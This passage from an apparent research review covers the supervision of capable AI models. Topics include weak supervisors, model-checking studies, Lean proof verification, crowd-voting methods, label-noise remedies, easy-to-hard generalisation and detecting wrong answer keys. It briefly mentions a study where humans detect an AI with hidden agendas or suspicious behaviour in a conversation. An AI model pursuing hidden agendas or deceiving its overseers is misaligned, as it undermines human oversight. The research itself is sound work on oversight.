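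*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied how well language models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Fifteen models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, both solved problems and checked answers, and a problem's difficulty was defined by how often the models solved it. Checkers recognised right answers less often on harder problems. Many of them worked out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer was more often wrong, so these models' ability to check an answer depended partly on their ability to solve the problem.

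The checkers' ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty, which counts against a simple version of the argument. It depended much more on which model had produced the answer. On mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes, while strong ones tended to carry an early error through an otherwise coherent solution. A question can therefore become harder to check when a stronger model answers it.

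As checkers became better at solving problems, their accuracy in judging answers to hard mathematics problems levelled off at about 65%, measured as the average of the rates at which they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Newer models would do better on these problems, but the people who supervise them do not improve as fast.

A weaker supervisor might also critique a stronger model's answer instead of judging the whole answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) tested this and found that critiques improved the stronger model both during training and when it answered questions. This can make supervision easier, because a useful critique may require understanding only one part of an answer. If the developer wants to use the revised answer as a label or a test result, someone still has to judge whether it is right.

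### When items are hard for people but easy for models

The worked example puts the person and the model on the same scale of difficulty, but the items that are hard for one may not be hard for the other. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the Rasch model to the answers of thousands of language models on six datasets. They compared the resulting difficulties with features often used to represent difficulty for people, such as school grade, question length and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak or close to zero. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another.

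These features are not human error rates, so part of the mismatch may come from measuring human difficulty poorly. Better measures give a closer match. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.52 between people's ratings of the difficulty of mathematics problems and the accuracy of 35 models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found strong correlations on nearly all their tasks, although the models still failed on some very easy items. Difficulty for people and difficulty for models clearly overlap, but far from completely.

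How much this weakens the argument depends on what the supervisor is doing. Suppose the model's overall accuracy is still 96%, but it is equally accurate on the items people find easy and the ones they find hard. Most of its errors are then on easy items, and the ordinary supervisor catches 87% of its errors overall instead of 57%. The supervisor's average accuracy would then be a fair guide to how well they can review the model's work.

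It would still be a poor guide to training. The model's advantage would be even more concentrated on the items that people find hard, and the person would be better than the model on the easiest 40%. On the hard items, human labels would be weak evidence of whether the model was right, and training on them would still do little to reward right answers over wrong ones. The model might need no correction on those items, but nobody could establish that from the labels.

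People can also do better than the model on some items. In the complementarity study, they slightly outperformed GPT-5-mini at detecting hidden agendas (83.3% against 81.7%). They were better at detecting social manipulation, and the model was better at detecting technical threats. A human objection on the kinds of items where people do better is informative even if the model is more accurate overall.

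### Help from tools and AI

People rarely have to supervise a model unaided. A search engine, a calculator or another model can raise their effective ability. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides favourable evidence from fact-checking. An AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters.

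The AI's confidence helped identify which sentences to leave to people. On the 280 sentences it was least confident about, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. When they saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much.

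Help can make people more accurate on items that are hard for the AI. But as raters became more practised, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the kinds of help that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate.

In the worked example, help that raised the ordinary supervisor's ability from 0 to 2 would raise the share of the model's errors the supervisor caught from 57% to 68%. If the model's ability then rose from 3 to 5, that share would fall to 63%. Help therefore has to improve as the model does, and it has to raise accuracy on the items the model gets wrong.

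Help from a model can raise people's accuracy without making them much better at catching its errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, seeing GPT-5-mini's two leading answers helped people mainly on items the model had got right. Their overall accuracy on the items it was unsure about still rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%.

The same study tried splitting each item into smaller questions and giving people the ones the model was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but lowered it by about 42 points on GPQA Diamond, though the number of items was small. It did not improve accuracy at detecting deception. Splitting helps only if the smaller questions include the relevant one, and for a conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening but none about whether the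 AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

### Machine-checked proofs

A supervisor who uses a computer to check mathematical proofs does not become less reliable as the problems get harder. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean, a program that verifies proofs written as computer code. Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A harder theorem may need a longer proof, which takes more time to check, but the individual steps are no harder to check, so a wrong proof is no more likely to pass.

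This is an exception to the second step of the argument, and it now covers research mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers without code because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a checker catches.

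A proof checker shows that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the intended one. The Xena post gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its type for natural numbers, which includes zero. The resulting statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, although no proof of it could pass. It is more dangerous to write a formal statement that is easier to prove than the intended one, because a valid proof of it will pass.

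For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI did not claim that it does. One paper is meant to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. Someone who saw only that the code had passed could easily think the checker had verified the conjecture.

Reading the statement is usually much easier than reading the proof, but it can also get harder as the mathematics does. The company Axiom used AI to produce a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The meaning of the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the existence of the proof is by far the best evidence that those definitions are right, presumably because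 a serious mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false.

People also have to check that the code runs. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the Xena author ran out of memory trying to check it. The proof did compile on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checker itself can have faults, and Lean's developers found one in its core in 2026. But such faults don't make errors steadily more likely as the mathematics gets harder.

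Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are optimistic about AI's role in translating all of mathematics into code but warn that doing so carelessly could cause lasting damage. One reason for care is that many later theorems may depend on each definition.

Few of the questions that developers ask about AI systems have a formal statement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging whether honesty test results show that a more capable model will be honest in use. There is no agreed rule for marking the answer, and developers cannot safely find out by trial and error. Where a precise statement does exist, proof checking is a large gain. A checker can confirm that a program meets a specification, so people need to use their judgement only in writing the specification, not in checking the proof.

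### Small models and random errors in place of human supervisors

Experiments on oversight often replace people with a cheaper substitute. The simplest method is to add random errors to true labels, which creates the uniform supervisor. Such an experiment could match people's average accuracy and still greatly overestimate how well oversight works. In the worked example, the simulated supervisor would catch 87% of the model's errors instead of 57%. A student would also seem to need about twice as many labels on hard items as it would with error-free labels, when the real factor was at least 70.

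Small models are better substitutes for people because their errors also depend on the item. But the items that are hard for a small model may not be the ones that are hard for people. If the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated, a small model with an average accuracy of 87% would also be right on about 87% of the items people find hardest, as a uniform supervisor with the same average accuracy would be.

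The bias can also go the other way. The same items may be hard for a small model and a large one trained on similar data, perhaps more often than for a person and the large model. The small model would then miss more of the large one's errors than a person with the same average accuracy would. Without measurements on the same items, an experimenter cannot tell whether a small model makes oversight look too easy or too hard.

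Burns and colleagues also point out that their strong models had learned from text containing a great deal of human-level work on similar tasks, so weak labels may have needed only to bring out knowledge the models already had. Future models may have to work on problems for which no such text exists, and weak labels may then be less effective.

Matching the supervisor's average error is also not enough, because a student may copy some errors and filter out others. Li and Cai show that the same problem arises when a student learns from a weighted mixture of several supervisors' labels. The weights that make the mixture most accurate can produce a much worse student than the best weights would. In their example, the most accurate mixture almost ignores a supervisor who makes large errors. The student cannot represent most of those errors and would filter them out, so it should rely heavily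 on that supervisor.

A more direct approach is to use people as the weak supervisors, on problems that they find hard but experts can solve. Bowkis and colleagues recommend such tests, scored against the experts' answers. They also suggest using completed research whose results appeared too late for the model to have learned them. Both tests let researchers measure accuracy on hard items and see whether people's errors there are close to random or lean towards the wrong answer, which determines whether collecting more labels would help. The tests can cover only problems that someone has already solved, so applying their results to harder ones still requires an assumption about how human errors change with difficulty.

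## Using difficulty estimates to improve supervision

A developer who knows which items are hard can collect more labels for them, send them to experts or leave them out of training. How well each option works depends largely on whether those items mislead people or only make them guess.

### More votes

On a two-choice item, extra votes help only if the typical annotator is right more than half the time. The next table shows how often a majority vote is right when annotators err independently.

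| Accuracy of each annotator | 5 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 75% | 98% |
| 51% | 52% | 53% | 58% |
| 27% | 13% | 5% | Almost 0% |

A majority vote needs about 65 annotators to reach 95% accuracy if they are right 60% of the time, and about 6,800 if they are right 51% of the time.

Accuracy can fall below 50% even among professionals. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked 20 art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to estimate the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting the price above $30,000, while the majority vote had only a 10% chance. Most artworks are cheap, so a professional who doesn't recognise a work reasonably guesses a low price. But a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter, so the shared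 knowledge outweighs what a few voters may know about the particular work.

Difficulty estimates that rely on disagreement miss items that nearly all annotators give the same wrong label, because the agreement makes these items look easy. According to Han and colleagues, how to deal with a crowd in which most annotators do worse than chance is an open problem.

### Asking people to predict the vote

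Prelec and colleagues found a way to recover the correct answer to some questions that the majority gets wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. The method then selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know Philadelphia as a large, historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who answer yes expect nearly everyone to agree, and people who answer no also expect most others to say yes. The average predicted share of "yes" votes is therefore very high, and the actual share is lower. The correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular because it gets more votes than people predicted.

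A simple model shows why this works. Suppose people know that 95% of a crowd would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania and 67% would if it were not, but they do not know which is the case. Their predictions of the yes vote will lie between 67% and 95%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual vote is 67%, which is below nearly any average of those predictions. For Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina, suppose the figures are 67% if it is the capital and 17% if it is not. The actual vote is again 67%, which is now the top of the range.

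| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who vote no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are the same for both cities and only the predictions differ, so no method that uses only votes and confidence levels can get both answers right.

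In tests on 490 items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The tests came from seven studies, and in each one, after correcting for chance, the rule's answers agreed best with the truth. In one study, 25 dermatologists judged from photographs whether skin lesions were malignant.

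The rule made 48% fewer errors than majority vote on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge questions. Each statement about a capital named the state's largest city, which is an unusually tempting wrong answer. The general knowledge questions were also misleading, because Prelec and colleagues chose them so that the majority would be wrong about half the time. But people could not predict the votes on these questions well. On 81% of them, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority.

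The rule also requires some people to have evidence that the majority lacks. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec describes some evidence as widely known and some as concentrated in small groups. If nobody in the crowd has heard of Harrisburg, there is no informed minority. The rule also cannot help with a photograph too blurred for anyone to recognise, and it will give the wrong answer if all the available evidence points to that answer.

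People may also manipulate the result by understating the vote they expect for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest a payment scheme that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions. The main drawback for a labelling project is having to ask a second question about every item, and to ask more people than usually label it. The studies used groups of about 12 to 51 people, while many labelling projects collect three to five labels. But the rule works on a single item, whereas GLAD and similar models need each annotator's labels on many items.

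### Sending hard items to experts

Experts can be worth their higher price on hard items. If ordinary annotators are right 60% of the time, it takes a majority vote of eleven of them to match an expert who is right 75% of the time, and about 40 to match one who is right 90% of the time. If they are right only 27% of the time, a majority vote cannot match either expert, however many of them vote.

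An expert would often help most on items that mislead other labellers, and these are also the hardest items to find from votes.

Experts can also share a mistake, as the art professionals did, and then a panel of them may do worse than one expert. The surprisingly popular rule corrected much of the professionals' bias. In effect, it classified a work as expensive if about 25% of them voted for a high price, instead of 50%.

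Even without a shared bias, expert labels can be unreliable on the hardest questions, as the specialists' errors on GPQA show.

### Training on probabilities

Annotation models give a probability for each possible label, but developers often keep only the most probable label. An item with a 51% chance of being positive then gets the same training label as one with a 99% chance. Training the student model on the probabilities instead can reduce the influence of the doubtful item.

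Han and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in a simulation. They generated 1,024 items with 32 features each, and gave each item a probability of being positive that depended on its features. They then tried to recover the weight of each feature and repeated the experiment 32 times. From best to worst, the methods were:

- fit a linear regression to the log odds of each item being positive
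- do the same after adding random noise to the log odds
- use each item twice in a logistic regression, once as positive and once as negative, weighted by the two probabilities
- draw one label at random according to the probabilities
- take the most probable label

In this simulation, random labels are better than the most probable ones because they keep some information about how quickly items become more certain farther from the boundary. Random labels are mixed near the boundary and nearly all the same on each side far from it. A straight boundary perfectly separates the most probable labels, so they show only where that boundary is.

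The simulation is a best case, because Han and colleagues used the true probabilities. They also measured errors in the estimated weights rather than in the predictions. A student can badly misestimate the size of the weights and still put most items on the correct side of the boundary.

With real annotators, the probabilities may be most misleading on the items that matter most. In the earlier batch of 100 items, GLAD gave odds of about 2.5 million to one in favour of unanimous labels, including the wrong ones. In the weighted method, a wrong label with those odds does about as much harm as an ordinary wrong label, but it could do much more harm in a linear regression on the log odds, where extreme values strongly influence the fit. The method that did best in the simulation may therefore be the most sensitive to mistakes that annotators share.

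Wullschleger and colleagues tried a simpler version on their six datasets, training students on the share of votes for each label instead of the winning label. The students' F1 scores rose on five datasets and fell slightly on the photographs of lookalike animals. Their Brier scores, which measure the accuracy of predicted probabilities, worsened on three of the six. A vote share is a crude estimate of probability because it weights good and bad annotators equally and can take only a few values when an item has three votes.

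### Noise correction and easy-first training

Another approach is to train the student on every annotator's labels while allowing for their mistakes. In *noise correction*, the student predicts the true label, and a model of the annotator converts this into a prediction of the label that the annotator will give:

P(annotator gives label l) = Σ<sub>k</sub> P(true label is k) × P(annotator gives l when the true label is k)

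Training compares this prediction with the label the annotator actually gave. Suppose a student thinks a tooth has an 80% chance of decay, and a dentist who finds 60% of decay and clears 95% of healthy teeth reports none. Without correction, the student had given this label a probability of only 20%, so training strongly lowers its estimate of decay. With correction, the predicted probability of the dentist's label is

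0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 51%

The label is no longer surprising, and training pushes the student's estimate down only about a fifth as strongly. An item response model can reduce this effect further for a hard X-ray, where the dentist is more likely to miss decay.

Easy-first training, also called curriculum learning, uses the difficulty estimates to decide when to train the student on each item. In the version that Wullschleger and colleagues tested, an item response model first estimates difficulties from the annotators' labels. Before each pass through the data, the same model estimates the student's ability on the same scale, and the student trains only on items at or below that level, so harder items are added as the student improves.

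They compared these methods with training on majority votes and with several existing methods, running each one ten times per dataset. The next table gives the average F1 scores on test items with true labels. AnnotMix, an existing method, trains on blends of pairs of items and annotators. The noise correction and easy-first columns use the version with one difficulty number per item. The last column gives the student's score when trained on true labels.

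| Dataset | Majority vote | AnnotMix | Noise correction | Easy-first | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike animals | 0.798 | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.816 | 0.909 |
| Music genres | 0.635 | 0.695 | 0.683 | 0.691 | 0.783 |
| Film reviews | 0.688 | 0.714 | 0.702 | 0.675 | 0.697 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.682 | 0.691 | 0.680 | 0.687 | 0.677 |
| CIFAR-10H | 0.885 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
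| CIFAR-10N | 0.914 | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.918 | 0.933 |

No method significantly improved both F1 and calibration over majority vote. A student is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right. AnnotMix had the best F1 scores overall but poor calibration. The easy-first method in the table improved both measures on average, but the gain in calibration could be due to chance.

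As the last column shows, true labels were hardly better than majority votes on the film reviews, sentence pairs and CIFAR-10H, so wrong labels did little harm to the students there. Where AnnotMix beat true labels on these datasets, the reason was probably that blending items generally helps with small or difficult training sets. Wrong labels made a large difference on the animals and music genres, but the remedies recovered only part of the loss. Easy-first training recovered about a sixth of it on the animals, and AnnotMix recovered about two fifths on the music genres.

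Wullschleger and colleagues did not tune each method's settings, which can change such comparisons substantially. They also ran a simulation in which the item response model was correct by design and about 45% of individual labels were wrong. Methods using that model did better than the best other crowd-learning method, but only when each item had enough labels. Real projects often have few labels per item and only a rough model of their annotators.

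Neither method is likely to fix mistakes that annotators share. If a model estimates annotator accuracy at 95% on a misleading item, noise correction will leave the wrong labels almost unchanged. Easy-first training may show the student such items early, because they look easy.

One experiment came close to testing this. Wullschleger and colleagues randomly chose 10% of the training items in two datasets and changed all the labels on each one in the same way, so that correct annotators now agreed on a wrong answer. Easy-first training with one difficulty number per item was the only method that both reduced memorisation of these wrong labels and improved test performance compared with majority-vote training, though the test improvement was not significant. Because the items were chosen at random, their content did not predict the errors. Errors on recognisable kinds of hard item could be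 easier for a student to learn.

### Keeping only confident labels

A simpler remedy is to discard the labels most likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues tried this with weak supervisors and strong students, keeping only the 5% to 20% of items in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. Discarding labels helped when the supervisor's labels were about 60% accurate, but not once their accuracy reached about 70% to 80%. The result was the same for language tasks and chess puzzles, even though the supervisors' confidence usually predicted their accuracy well.

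The formula for random errors suggests why. It makes a label that is right 60% of the time worth only 4% of a correct label, and one that is right 80% of the time worth 36%. If a developer keeps a fifth of the labels, and accuracy is 60% overall but 80% among those kept, the smaller set is worth 7% as much as a full set of correct labels, compared with 4% for all the labels. But if overall accuracy is already 80%, the full set is worth 36%, and even a perfectly labelled fifth would be worth only 20%.

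This calculation is only a rough guide, because a weak model's errors are not random and discarding items changes the mix of items in the student's training data. The confident labels come mostly from items that are easy for the supervisor, so the student may get no training on the kinds of item where it needs to outperform the supervisor.

Burns and colleagues also tried several standard defences against wrong labels. A training objective designed to tolerate label noise did not help, and neither did adding random noise to the labels. They did not tune these methods carefully, so better-tuned versions might work.

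### Training on easy items and testing on hard ones

If students can learn from easy items how to solve hard ones, developers may need labels only for the items people can judge reliably. Researchers study this generalisation separately from labelling errors by training students on easy items with correct labels.

Burns and colleagues used the ratings of Lichess chess puzzles to measure how difficult the puzzles are for people. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1300, then compared them with the same models before this training. Training on easy puzzles improved average performance on the whole test set. It often helped on puzzles somewhat harder than the training puzzles, up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 or higher, the trained models did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse.

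The models had seen chess games in their earlier training, so they could already solve some hard puzzles. Training on easy puzzles may have taught them to prefer the kinds of move that solve those. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of difficulty here, because they cover the whole solution and the models had to predict only its first move.

On language tasks, Burns and colleagues counted an item as easy if even small models could learn to answer it. They used only correct labels and found that, for the same number of training items, including harder ones generally made students more accurate. This suggests that labelling only easy items lowers accuracy even when every label is right. Still, large models trained on easy items often did well. Results were also better when GPT-4 ranked the items by difficulty, but its rankings were noisy, so some hard items may have ended up in the easy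 training set.

Other studies from the same period reached different conclusions. Kordi and colleagues describe two from 2024. In one, Hase and colleagues found that language models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data. In the other, Sun and colleagues found that ordinary training on easy data did not always generalize to harder problems, but that reward models, which score answers, could. A 2025 study by Pikus and colleagues instead got the best results from training on the hardest examples.

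Kordi and colleagues suspected that coarse or human-based measures of difficulty explained part of the disagreement. They divided each of six datasets into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest, using Rasch difficulties they had estimated from thousands of language models. They then trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this with seven models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

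Training usually helped most on groups close in difficulty to the training group. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of questions from many academic subjects, models trained on the easiest group did well on the next few groups, but much worse from about the middle of the difficulty scale upwards. On some datasets, training on hard questions also transferred poorly to easy ones. For example, models trained on the hardest group of a set of reasoning problems did worse on easy problems than they had before training.

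These results show limits to generalisation, but they don't directly apply to human supervision, because the groups reflect difficulty for language models, while a supervisor can reliably label items that are easy for people. Kordi and colleagues point out that some of the hardest questions for models may be among the easiest for people. Items that people can label reliably may therefore vary widely in difficulty for the student, which could explain why Hase and colleagues got better results.

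The training sets were also small. The six datasets had 756 to 12,032 items, so each group contained only about 76 to 1,200. The models had already been trained to follow instructions, and further training on so few items may have added little. The chess results are closer to the human case because the ratings come from human players and most of the training sets had 50,000 puzzles. In chess too, the benefit did not extend to the hardest puzzles.

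### Finding wrong answer keys

Difficulty estimates can also help developers check the answer keys used to evaluate a model. Land and Bikel fit two curves to 114 models' answers on each item. In one, the probability of matching the key approaches 0 as ability rises, and in the other it approaches 1. They rank items by how much better the first curve fits than the second. They first estimate the models' abilities from items on which abler models generally do better, so that wrong keys have little effect on the estimates.

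Suppose 60% of the weakest models choose the answer in the key, but only 5% of the strongest do. The curve with a limit of 1 cannot fall as ability rises, so it fits these answers badly, while the curve with a limit of 0 fits them well. The item would therefore be near the top of the list.

The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it could analyse. The next table compares it with other ways of ranking the same items. The first column counts only wrong keys, and the second also counts ambiguous items.

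| Ranking method | Top 200 | Top 874 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the two curves | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Disagreement of the ten ablest models with the key | 91.5% | 78.6% |
| GLAD | 81.5% | 67.7% |
| Disagreement of all models with the key | 73.5% | 66.2% |

Most of the benefit comes from giving more weight to stronger models. Counting how many of the ten best models give a different answer from the key works almost as well as comparing curves. But comparing curves uses every model's answers and avoids an arbitrary choice of how many top models to count.

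About 3% of the items that the method did not flag were also wrong or ambiguous. That implies roughly 550 missed items, compared with about 700 found, so a developer cannot assume that the remaining keys are right. The method also could not analyse items on which every generative model gave the same answer, because such items show no relationship with ability. All the models disagreed with the key on 27 of these items, which Land and Bikel checked by hand.

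Wrong keys were much more common in some collections than in others. The method flagged fewer than 1% of the items in the two collections of mathematics questions with a single final answer, but 32% of the items in one set of difficult comparisons between chatbot replies. Many of the errors came from automatic labelling rules. In some comparisons, for example, the key favoured a short reply over a detailed one that contained a planted mistake, even though the short reply could be less useful. Other errors came from older datasets whose answers nobody had rechecked.

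These hit rates depend on GPT-5.4's judgement. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models in the panel, but removing it left the ranking almost unchanged. Land and Bikel reviewed the top items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted a key when the question was ambiguous. A mistake shared by most strong models could still affect both the ranking and GPT-5.4's judgements.

The method also needs a large and varied panel. With all 114 models, 98% of the top 100 items had wrong keys, but this fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven.

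A hard item with a correct key can look like one with a wrong key if weak models guess and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong option. The method flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it analysed. One asks which of four molecules has a certain kind of symmetry, and the models that did not choose the keyed answer mostly chose the same simpler molecule. Land and Bikel count all six as false alarms, but only because they assume the experts' key is right, which they did not have the expertise to check.

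For this reason, they describe the flagged items as "a review queue and not a relabeling". Automatically replacing each flagged key with the strong models' answer would correct many errors, but would also turn some of the models' mistakes into official answers. Later models would then gain points for repeating those mistakes and lose points for avoiding them. If an answer has a formal proof, a proof checker may be able to verify it. Otherwise, someone has to work out the answer without relying on the models' votes.
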